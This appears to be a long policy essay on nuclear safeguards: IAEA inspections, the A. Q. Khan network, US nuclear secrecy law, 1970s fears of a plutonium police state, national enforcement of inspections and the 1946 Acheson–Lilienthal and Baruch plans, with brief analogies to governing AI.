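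World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 3,011 visits to 1,314 sites that year, including 183 short-notice visits. The number of sites has since grown, while the number of visits has stayed about the same. Better equipment and limited money partly explain this. Member states agreed to hold the 2026 budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, despite rising prices. A tight budget may have restrained the IAEA as much as any principle, since an agency that can barely pay for its current visits is unlikely to seek more.

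By June 2025, 99 states had an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material, under which the IAEA suspends many of its ordinary procedures. This saves effort, but the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about the eleven states that still had an old version of the arrangement at the end of 2025, because it gets too little information.

Ordinary people rarely encounter the system. Safeguards cover uranium, plutonium and thorium, so a car factory, a bank or a newspaper has nothing to declare. Hospitals can use most radioactive isotopes without involving the IAEA, although national safety rules apply. Physicists can study stars, semiconductors or even neutrons without international inspectors reading their results, though governments keep weapons research secret. The Additional Protocol also covers uranium mines, some research on making nuclear fuel, and factories that make parts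 for enrichment machines, but the list is still short enough for a government official to compile.

All this fits the chokepoint explanation, but the number of sites to inspect also stayed small because of how the industry developed. If plutonium had become an ordinary fuel, trucked between hundreds of plants, as some people feared in the 1970s, fissile material would have been just as necessary for a bomb but much harder to monitor.

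### Gas centrifuges

Early enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world and used as much electricity as a city. The gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins very fast and throws the heavier molecules outwards, does the same work with a small fraction of the power. A centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel. It also leaks very little, because the gas inside is below atmospheric pressure. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, and Western governments exposed it in 2009 before it began operating.

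Centrifuges also allow a country with a lawful stock of reactor fuel to produce weapons material in far less time than it took to make the fuel. A plant needs at least 140 kg of natural uranium to obtain 1 kg of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment, the level for a power station, 25 kg of material contains that amount, and at 60% less than 2 kg does. By the time uranium is enriched enough for a reactor, most of the uranium-238 has been removed and most of the enrichment work is done.

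An enrichment plant can be legal, fully inspected and still worrying. If it switches to making material for weapons, inspectors may detect the change within weeks, but other governments must then react in the time that remains. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists better safeguards at enrichment plants among the areas where the agency wants outside help.

Allison and Herzog fear that secret nuclear programmes will become easier to hide. They suggest that 3D printing could produce centrifuge parts outside export controls, and that AI systems could replace some of the experienced engineers a secret programme now needs. Commercial competition drives these tools forward, whereas detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. They model the balance as the proliferator's ability to hide minus the world's ability to detect, with starting values of 20 and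 50. The result, −30, favours the detectors, but faster growth in the ability to hide eventually reverses it. The numbers are illustrative, so the model cannot show when, or whether, this will happen. They also cite Montgomery, a sceptic who thinks states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past.

Iraq provides one serious precedent for a hidden programme. Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared sites and largely missed Iraq's secret work, and the discovery of that work led to the Additional Protocol. Even now, the IAEA can conclude for only some states that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2025 it did so for 75 states, while for another 95 it could conclude only that their declared material was in peaceful use.

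### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He copied centrifuge designs and took them home, along with knowledge of which firms supplied the parts. Pakistan made him head of its enrichment programme, which produced highly enriched uranium in the 1980s.

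A. Q. Khan then became a supplier himself. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge designs and components to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. It had middlemen and workshops in several countries, including Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and a Malaysian factory made parts to order. Libya asked for enough components to build 10,000 centrifuges and received documents on weapon design.

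The network ran for about fifteen years. American and British intelligence penetrated it, and in October 2003 officials diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to Italy and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and he spent about five years under house arrest. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

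This was a bad failure for a system built around material. Khan was mostly selling knowledge and machine parts, so the IAEA had little to record in its accounts. A private workshop that never handled uranium could still help a government make a bomb. Export controls should have stopped the parts, but many were ordinary industrial goods or came from countries with weak laws.

Khan had made the machines easier to obtain, but his customers still had to produce the material, which was slow. They needed uranium, trained staff and a site they could keep secret. Iran first enriched uranium to reactor level in 2006, nearly twenty years after its first purchase. Libya never had a working enrichment plant. North Korea, another customer, already had plutonium.

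Traces of the material also helped to expose the trade in enrichment equipment. In 2003 inspectors wiped surfaces in Iran and found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared making. Tests on components from Pakistan later supported Iran's claim that most of the contamination had arrived on second-hand equipment.

Governments responded by tightening export laws, and the IAEA came to rely more on trade records, satellite images and published information. These measures reached businesses that earlier safeguards had not covered. Control became broader and less reliable, but officials were still looking for particular goods, such as special steels, vacuum pumps and high-speed motor controls, and did not need to watch whole populations.

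### Is the significant quantity too high?

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity." Later designs need less. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities roughly eightfold. If they were right, a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the amount that inspectors try to detect.

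The IAEA's figures are planning numbers for a state making its first bomb, including material lost in processing, rather than estimates of the smallest amount that could explode. Using them to decide how often to visit a plant is defensible, but they are less reassuring when the inspected state is technically advanced or has obtained a tested design, as Libya may have done.

If the significant quantity were cut eightfold, Iran's stock would amount to about 85 significant quantities, and the uncertainty at the plutonium plant would amount to 80. Many smaller sites that now hold less than one significant quantity would then hold at least one and need closer attention. Inspectors would have more to cover, and with the same budget each visit would probably become more cursory.

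A lower threshold would not make the measurements more accurate, though. If a plant's accounts are uncertain by 80 kg, inspectors cannot rule out the theft of one bomb's worth, whether that means 8 kg or 1 kg. The criticism is therefore most useful for smaller stores and research sites, where inspectors can measure a few kilograms accurately and the threshold determines whether they try. For the largest plutonium plants, governments can reduce the risk much more by limiting how many they build than by lowering the threshold.

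## Nuclear secrecy and the predicted plutonium police state

Safeguards rarely touch ordinary people, partly because governments never built the hundreds of plutonium plants that some planners of the 1970s expected. Lawyers and officials at the time predicted that guarding so much plutonium would require informers, wiretaps and mass house searches. The United States already had a law that let it censor what private citizens wrote about nuclear weapons. The NPT leaves domestic policing and secrecy to each government, so citizens could have faced harsh controls at home even though the regime was mild between countries.

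### Information that is secret from birth

Atomic secrecy in the United States began with the Second World War programme to build the bomb (Relyea 1981). Congress made it permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. Since 1954 the category has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy, except data the government has declassified.

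A document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if its author has never worked for the government or seen a classified paper. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret". Anyone who discloses it with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation breaks the law.

For decades the rule rarely came before a judge. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, had Scientific American destroy 3,000 copies of an issue containing the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied without a court order.

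In February 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy a draft article by the freelance writer Howard Morland and asked officials to check its accuracy. Morland explained how a hydrogen bomb works and said the information was already public. The officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily stopped publication. On 26 March he issued an injunction blocking publication until a full trial.

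Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, found that Morland's article contained previously unpublished ideas that could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that would not work. Bethe gave evidence for the government on this point. Warren did not think the article was a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work needs a large industry and many skilled people. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to Warren that the secret was harder to find than the magazine claimed.

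He then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed publication, he might help cause a thermonuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk". The argument has no obvious limit, since almost any loss of free speech looks small beside a slight chance of annihilation. Warren limited it by restraining only the technical passages, which he thought readers did not need to debate nuclear policy. But the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy was useless, which was hard to do without printing what a reporter had found out.

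The government also claimed the power to censor information from public sources if someone combined it in a dangerous way. While the injunction was in force, a reporter for the Milwaukee Sentinel spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. In a talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (1979), The Progressive's editor said he was not allowed to tell his audience whether the Sentinel's article was accurate.

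The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, which would put its end on 28 September. The government gave up after other newspapers published the secret, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* explains. The Progressive ran Morland's article in November 1979. No appeal court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and the rule is still law.

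### Secrecy from the bomb and secrecy from the ban

Nonproliferation was only partly responsible for the Progressive case. Congress passed the born-secret rule 22 years before the NPT opened for signature, when it was trying to protect the American monopoly on the bomb, and the United States would probably have had such a rule without any treaty. But by the time of the case, the government was also using the rule to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Secretary of State told the court that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread, and Warren accepted this.

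Two well-known critics of nuclear secrecy focus mainly on the effects of possessing nuclear weapons. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project, which the executive ran in secret with money most of Congress knew nothing about, became a model for later presidents. Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that Congress and the public have lost the power to decide whether to go to war because one leader can use these weapons to kill millions in minutes.

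If Wills and Scarry are right, countries that gave up the bomb avoided much of the harm they describe. The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so it did nothing to remove the secrecy around those weapons.

The ban requires some secrecy. The Netherlands and Germany have no nuclear weapons, but they classify the design of enrichment centrifuges, and A. Q. Khan's theft of such designs showed why. The secrecy binds a small number of engineers and firms, much as other defence and industrial secrets do. It hasn't stopped Dutch or German newspapers from attacking nuclear policy.

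### The forecast

In the early 1970s many planners expected uranium to run short. They proposed to separate plutonium from spent fuel and burn it in ordinary reactors, and later in fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. Lorries would have carried plutonium, a material suitable for bombs, between commercial plants. Critics called this a "plutonium economy".

In *Policing Plutonium*, a comment in a Harvard law journal, Russell Ayres (1975) asked what American law would look like in a plutonium economy. He noted that nuclear security had posed no serious threat to civil liberties in its first two decades. Spent fuel was too radioactive to steal easily, but a few people could carry purified plutonium, handle it without heavy shielding, and perhaps turn it into a crude bomb. Accounting would not stop a patient employee who stole small amounts within the permitted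 error of 0.5%.

The government would want to vet people with access to nuclear material, and in 1974 Congress had allowed it to investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty." Ayres thought officials might come to treat opposition to nuclear power as a sign of disloyalty. At the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, managers had already required workers to take lie-detector tests. They asked whether the workers belonged to the union, had talked to reporters, had taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had slept with a colleague. Workers who refused got menial jobs.

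Thieves might also come from outside the industry, and vetting employees would not find them. A report to the Atomic Energy Commission had recommended planning for an attack by fifteen trained men, up to three of them insiders, and called infiltration of suspect groups the most important kind of intelligence. Ayres doubted that courts would prevent such surveillance. They placed almost no limits on informers, and in 1971 and 1972 they had refused only five of 1,676 applications for wiretaps.

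His most alarming prediction was about the response to a theft. Plutonium gives off so little penetrating radiation that police could not find it from the street, so they would have to search inside houses. The Supreme Court had already let housing inspectors obtain warrants for whole areas without suspecting any particular home, and Ayres expected judges to extend this to a city with a hidden bomb. He thought curfews, military trials and brutal interrogations might follow. If the thieves gave the government only a few hours, its measures would "approach the establishment of tyranny".

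These steps depend on one another, and the worst of them require a theft that had not yet happened. Ayres also knew of ways to make theft harder, such as leaving some radioactive material in the plutonium or putting all the plants on one guarded site. But he was less concerned with how likely the emergency was than with when to weigh the loss of liberty. He argued that this had to be done before licensing the plutonium, because afterwards each new police power would seem reasonable and no judge would dare refuse it.

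John Barton, who had studied nuclear safeguards and civil liberties in 1975, argued in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* (1981) that even a short emergency could do lasting damage. Officials would remember what they had got away with, courts might approve it, and a frightened public might demand more. The American nuclear industry acquired some of the security that Ayres described without an emergency. The journalist Stuart Diamond (1981) reported that federal rules already required barriers, surveillance and alarms at nuclear sites, and deadly force when necessary.

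The British version of the forecast appeared in the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's *Sixth report* (1976), which went to Parliament that September. The commission was hard to accuse of hostility to nuclear power, since its chairman, Brian Flowers, was a nuclear physicist and it thought that abandoning nuclear power would be unwise.

But Flowers (1976), in *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, concluded that a determined group could build a crude plutonium bomb small enough to fit in a light vehicle. To prevent this, a security service would have to infiltrate organisations, watch nuclear workers and members of the public, search property and clear whole districts. The report recorded a fear of "gradual but inexorable infringements of personal freedom", and the commission found it remarkable that no official document it had seen showed any unease on the subject. It recommended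 that Britain not depend on plutonium for energy if there was a reasonable alternative.

The government accepted most of the report's recommendations in May 1977. The environment secretary, Peter Shore, promised in Parliament to consider security when new plants were at the design stage, partly to reduce the need for measures that might threaten civil liberties (Hansard, 1977). The Labour MP Leo Abse told him that a plutonium economy could lead to the world of Orwell's *1984*.

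Robert Jungk, an Austrian writer who had reported on nuclear scientists since the 1950s, made a broader claim in *The Nuclear State* (1977). Flowers and Ayres treated repression as a likely result of using plutonium fuel, while Jungk thought it was inherent in nuclear technology. He argued that reactors and reprocessing plants were so dangerous that their managers could not tolerate error, strikes or dissent, and that the discipline they imposed on workers would spread to everyone else. He described the French reprocessing plant at La Hague, where temporary workers were exposed to radiation in the dirtiest jobs. His claim has held up less well than theirs, because dozens of countries have since run reactors for decades without the general regimentation he predicted.

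### The bugging of Klaus Traube

When Jungk's book appeared, West Germany already had a scandal under way that seemed to prove him right. It involved Klaus Traube, a senior manager at the company building the country's fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. His father, a Jewish dentist, killed himself in 1936 under Nazi persecution, and Traube spent time in a labour camp as a teenager.

The domestic intelligence service learned that Traube had friends on the radical left and that one of his acquaintances was involved in terrorism. According to Time, officials feared that a nuclear expert would pass secrets to terrorists. Around New Year 1976, agents broke into his house and planted a microphone in an operation codenamed "Müll" (German for "rubbish"). Jungle World, a Berlin weekly, dates the bugging to 1975. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, approved the operation. The service also told Traube's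 employer of its suspicions, and he lost his job.

Nobody found evidence that Traube had passed on anything. The magazine Der Spiegel exposed the operation at the end of February 1977, and the word *Lauschangriff*, "eavesdropping attack", entered the German language. In December opposition members of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, asked how the government would dispel the fear that it had left Der Spiegel and a former head of the intelligence service alone over the leak of the secret files because both knew too much. Maihofer resigned in June 1978, partly because of the bugging and partly because of police failures in the search for the kidnapped industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer. Traube became one of the best-known German opponents of nuclear power.

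The affair closely matches Ayres's forecast in one respect, in that the state put a man under illegal surveillance because of his friends, who seemed so dangerous because he had access to nuclear knowledge. But it's hard to say how much of the suspicion came from the nuclear connection, since West Germany was then fighting left-wing terrorists who murdered judges, bankers and policemen, and its governments were also vetting teachers and railway workers for extremism. The press and parliament also brought down the responsible minister within about sixteen months of the exposure, an outside check that a tyranny lacks.

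### Why nobody fully tested the forecast

The United States never built the plutonium economy that Ayres described. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford said that American companies should not go ahead with reprocessing until the world could overcome the risk of proliferation. Two years earlier, India had tested a nuclear device made with reprocessed plutonium. On 7 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but uranium had turned out to be plentiful and no company wanted to pay for a plant. In October 1983 Congress stopped funding the country's demonstration breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after its estimated cost had risen from about $700 million to several billion.

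Civil liberties seem to have played a small part in these decisions. Ford and Carter were worried about other countries' bombs, and Congress about money. But the decisions left American plutonium inside spent fuel, where thieves could do little with it. A study excerpted in CCNR's *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection by a Canadian anti-nuclear group, had concluded that the threat of theft would arise only if the industry recycled plutonium or brought in reactors that needed highly enriched uranium.

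The retreat therefore explains part of the nuclear regime's mildness at home, which can't all be credited to restraint by the police or the courts. Officials didn't have to choose between catching plutonium thieves and respecting the privacy of whole cities, because there was almost no commercial plutonium to steal.

France comes closest to a test of the prediction. It separates about 10 tonnes of plutonium a year at La Hague, or about 1,250 significant quantities, and sends it by road to a fuel factory in the south. More than twenty French reactors use fuel made there. Gendarmes escort the shipments, the state treats their timing and routes as defence secrets, and a special command vets people who work at nuclear sites. These are real restrictions, and they fall mostly on nuclear workers and on campaigners who follow the lorries.

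The French police have used much wider powers, but for reasons unrelated to plutonium. Under the state of emergency that followed the November 2015 attacks in Paris, in which the killers used rifles and homemade explosives, police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant. A historian who found such searches in a plutonium economy could easily mistake plutonium for their cause.

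Japan is a weaker test because its plutonium plans went badly. It ran a modest reprocessing plant at Tokai from 1977, relied on France and Britain for most of its reprocessing, and spent decades trying to open a much larger plant at Rokkasho. Its breeder reactor at Monju hardly ran after a sodium leak in 1995. But Japan held tonnes of separated plutonium for many years without compulsory background checks on nuclear workers, which regulators introduced only in the 2010s. American officials thought this lax. Unless Japan was lucky, its experience contradicts the idea that any democracy with plutonium will have to vet its workers intensively.

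Britain also reprocessed fuel for decades and has about 140 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium, nearly all at Sellafield in north-west England. In 1976 Parliament let the industry's own constables carry guns, and a dedicated armed force still protects nuclear sites. Flowers had said that his commission was worried about the next fifty years, a period that ends in 2026. Britain has the plutonium he feared but did not develop a plutonium economy, since it never sent the material out to a network of commercial reactors.

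### When a controlled material becomes common

All three countries kept large amounts of plutonium in a few places, so they show that quantity alone does not produce a police state. They say much less about a country where hundreds of firms handle the material. The number of sites matters because Ayres's emergency needs only one successful theft. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has a one in a thousand chance of losing a bomb's worth of plutonium in any year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one theft would be:

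5 sites: 1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 14%

300 sites: 1 − 0.999^9,000 ≈ 99.99%

A government with five sites could reasonably treat a mass search as a remote possibility, but with three hundred it would have to plan for one, and probably several. More guards would make each site less likely to trigger a search, but they would also mean more vetting and surveillance.

No government has had to respond to such a theft, but the search for one of the Boston Marathon bombers in April 2013 gives some idea of how one might behave. Police went from house to house through about twenty blocks of the suburb of Watertown, and the authorities asked people across the Boston area to stay indoors, all to find one wounded young man whose brother had died in a gunfight with police hours earlier. Ayres was probably right that a government would do at least as much to find a stolen bomb, and that most people would support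 it. But the Boston emergency ended within a day. A search for plutonium with no known thief might go on for weeks, and if thefts became regular, the emergency powers might never lapse.

This limits how much the chokepoint can explain. Physics makes fissile material necessary for a bomb, but government policy and low uranium prices kept the material out of ordinary commerce. Ayres's advice to decide early was sound, because a government can refuse to license an industry much more easily than it can close one that people depend on for jobs and electricity. The cheap, widespread AI that Matthew Barnett fears would resemble the plutonium economy.

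The United States also lost little by giving up plutonium fuel because it had plenty of uranium and coal. France and Japan, which had few energy resources of their own, kept reprocessing spent fuel despite American objections. Governments restricted plutonium mainly where they had little to gain from using it widely.

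## Enforcement through states

The nonproliferation regime left Ford, Carter and the governments of France and Japan free to make their own decisions about plutonium, because the IAEA deals with governments and has no authority over companies or scientists. This may be why the regime stayed mild. If so, an international body that gave orders directly to firms, or punished countries over their governments' objections, would probably be more dangerous. The great powers discussed such a body in 1946 but never built it. Western Europe later built one, Euratom, which has inspected nuclear companies since about 1960.

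### The state's part in an inspection

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT has to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a 1972 model text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints. At the end of 2025, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia belonged to the treaty but had no agreement in force, so the IAEA had no right under the treaty to inspect anything there.

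The state first sets up its own accounting system. Plant operators measure their uranium and plutonium and report to a national office, which must tell the IAEA about any change in stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Leaving the bookkeeping to the state saves the IAEA a lot of work. It also makes companies accountable for their records to their own government, which is in turn accountable to the IAEA.

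The IAEA's Director General proposes inspectors by name, giving their nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse each one. If the state objects to an inspector later, the IAEA must propose someone else. If a state refuses so many people that inspections suffer, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that does not reply within three months is considered to have accepted the inspector. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors working there. Director General Rafael Grossi protested, but Iran's safeguards agreement allowed it.

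Inspectors also need visas. The 1972 model asks states to grant them "as quickly as possible", which leaves room for delay. The Additional Protocol gives states one month and requires the visas to be valid for at least a year, and for multiple entries where needed.

For routine visits, the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most other sites. It may make some visits unannounced. The Additional Protocol sometimes allows two hours' notice, but only for buildings on a site that inspectors are already visiting. The notice must be in writing and give reasons. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may accompany the inspectors but not delay them.

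The 1972 model even caps the amount of routine inspection. The limit for a power reactor is a sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 days. A site with no more than five "effective kilograms" of material, a measure that gives less weight to less enriched uranium, gets at most one routine inspection a year. For plants that handle plutonium, the annual limit is:

30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, in effective kilograms

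One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, so for a plant separating 8 tonnes a year:

30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,680 inspector-days, or about nine inspector-years

This is a lot of inspection for one plant, roughly a fifth of the days IAEA inspectors spent in the field worldwide in 2023. But the limit grows with the square root of the plutonium, so a plant with four times as much plutonium has a limit only twice as high.

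Governments can protect secrets through what the Additional Protocol calls managed access. A state might cover a control panel or lead inspectors along a set route to hide a commercial process or details that would help someone build a bomb. The inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear work. If a state says it cannot admit them to certain locations, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, for instance by letting them take samples nearby.

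Once inside, inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. If they want a valve opened, they have to ask the operator. Neither text gives them any power to arrest anyone, seize documents or force a door. If the IAEA has inadequate information, it can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board can call on it to comply without delay and can report it to the Security Council, as it did after North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

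### Police officers and judges

Governments have to use their own laws to require factory owners to admit inspectors, because a safeguards agreement does not by itself oblige owners to do so. These laws differ from country to country.

In Britain, the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* lets the nuclear regulator order any person to supply information that the IAEA needs under the Additional Protocol. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. IAEA inspectors may enter the places that the Protocol covers, but only on its terms, including any arrangements for managed access. If someone obstructs them, they can ask a police constable for help, and the constable may use "such reasonable force as he considers necessary". British officials who want to search for evidence of an offence must first convince a magistrate, on oath, that they have reasonable grounds for a warrant, which lasts a month.

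Most offences under the act carry only a fine, but anyone who lies to the inspectors, or discloses a company's information without permission, can go to prison for two years. An official who leaks a firm's secrets therefore risks a heavier sentence than an owner who locks the inspectors out. A 1978 act also limits inspectors' older right to enter declared nuclear plants. Its section on *Safeguards on nuclear material* lets them use that right only in the cases that Britain's safeguards agreement specifies.

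American law gives owners more protection. The federal government must authorise any inspection in the United States under the Additional Protocol, according to OpenJurist's *22 USC 8121*. The next sections of the same law, printed in GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, normally require federal officials to ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a federal judge for a warrant. It must swear that the visit is within the Protocol's terms and list what it will search and seize. It must also show either specific evidence that a declaration is wrong or a neutral plan for choosing sites, so that officials cannot target a company they dislike. When the IAEA gives two hours' notice or less, the government may enter without consent or a warrant, but only where the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional rule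 against unreasonable searches, permits it.

Inspectors may not see financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the Protocol requires it. An owner who wilfully obstructs an authorised visit can face a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, after a chance to argue the case before an administrative judge.

The American version of the Protocol also has a national-security exclusion, which lets the United States withhold places, information and activities "of direct national security significance" from both its declarations and inspectors. The United States decides for itself what qualifies. The law, published on GovInfo, requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times and bars inspectors who are nationals of countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism. Before sending the IAEA the American list of sites, the President must show it to Congress and certify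 that each agency with a security interest has examined every entry.

Britain and the United States, as recognised nuclear powers, accept these inspections voluntarily. The IAEA expects countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Germany, to accept every measure in the Model Additional Protocol. These countries can use managed access to limit what inspectors see, but they may not exclude whole sites on grounds of national security. The unequal treatment that India called apartheid therefore also applies to the right to keep inspectors out.

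In both countries the person who uses force is a local official, and local courts can hear complaints about what that official does. A scientist in a country without independent courts has no such protection. The Protocol's preamble restates the IAEA's duty to respect "the rights of individuals", but it gives individuals no way to complain. Enforcement through states keeps an international body from becoming a police force, but it also leaves the IAEA with no power to intervene if a government jails someone for talking to inspectors or uses a nuclear law to silence a critic.

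### From the Board to the Security Council

Inspectors can only report a breach. The Board makes the formal finding, as *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* sets out. The Board can also act without proof of a breach. It may find that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, which puts the burden on the state to explain itself. Before making this finding, the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. States can take most other disputes with the IAEA to a panel of three arbitrators, but they can't appeal this finding.

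The IAEA's Statute provides a second route to the Security Council. It requires the Agency to notify the Council if the Agency's work raises questions within the Council's competence, which covers threats to international peace. The Board relied on both provisions in its June 2025 resolution on Iran.

The Board has used its powers sparingly. The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance to that date, in Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance. South Korea's cooperation counted in its favour, and its alliance with the United States probably did too.

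The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off IAEA assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment it has supplied, and suspend a member's privileges. These penalties would matter little to a government that has decided to build a bomb. Anything harsher has to come from the Security Council or from governments acting on their own.

The vote of 9 September 2026 on Iran shows how far the procedure can go. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution. Their resolution also sent the Security Council a June 2026 resolution in which the Board had called on Tehran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) described the vote as a diplomatic move to increase pressure on Iran.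 bne IntelliNews reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, told state television that Iran had not broken its obligations. Tehran blames the American and Israeli attacks for the inspectors' lack of access.

At the time of the vote, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, including its three enrichment plants (Al-Monitor, 2026). Three countries with some of the world's strongest armed forces were demanding access, but the inspectors could only record that they did not have it.

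Russia or China could veto new sanctions on Iran, but in the 2015 nuclear deal the permanent members agreed on a way round the veto. Any of the main parties to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, which would let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and six old resolutions came back into force the next month. The UK government (2025), in a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, told the IAEA's Board that every UN member now had to apply them.

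Russia and China said the snapback was invalid. Both trade with Iran, and China buys most of the oil Iran exports. The Security Council imposes sanctions by instructing governments, which then have to make their own banks, ports and companies comply. So even when no country can veto a penalty, a large one can weaken it by declining to enforce it at home.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* argues that the Security Council should pass "generic" resolutions before anyone knows which state they will affect. If the Board later found a state in non-compliance, inspectors would automatically gain stronger powers, and the state's friends would have less chance to protect it. A permanent member might accept a general rule more readily than a penalty against a particular ally, but the Russian and Chinese governments can work out who is likely to break the rules, and the Council has never adopted such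 a resolution.

An accused state therefore gets many chances to answer, negotiate and find allies. These chances protect it against a hasty or malicious accusation, but they also give more time to a state that really is building a bomb.

### A plan to own the dangerous plants

In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, its government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, how an international body might control atomic energy. Most of the ideas came from a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity and dam-building agency, and particularly from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, published that March, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

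The consultants rejected the kind of system that the world later adopted, in which each country runs its own nuclear plants and inspectors check that none of the output goes into bombs. The equipment would be much the same whether or not a country wanted bombs, so the inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. Watching every plant would also take a large corps of foreign investigators, and the consultants expected their prying to cause constant friction.

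The report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that made fissile material, and do its own research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as using medical isotopes or running small research reactors. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plenty of warning and still have the plants on their own.

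This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Under the NPT an enrichment plant is often legal, and inspectors must work out what it is for. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan any enrichment plant outside the Authority's control would have been illegal, whatever its purpose. So an international body with much more power over the nuclear industry might have needed to pry less into everything else. Matthew Barnett, by contrast, expects that the authority needed to enforce an AI ban would also have to surveil ordinary people.

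President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. In his speech of 14 June 1946 he kept the Authority but added penalties, which the consultants had left out, for anyone who held a bomb illegally, separated bomb material without a licence, seized one of the Authority's plants or wilfully obstructed its work. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

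Baruch did not propose an international army, so the punishments would have depended on the armed forces of member states. Punishing a large country could easily have started a world war. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the language about swift and sure punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse it.

### The Soviet refusal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy every existing bomb within three months. Each would then pass laws to punish violators on its own territory. He offered no international inspection, and the Americans would not give up their bombs on those terms.

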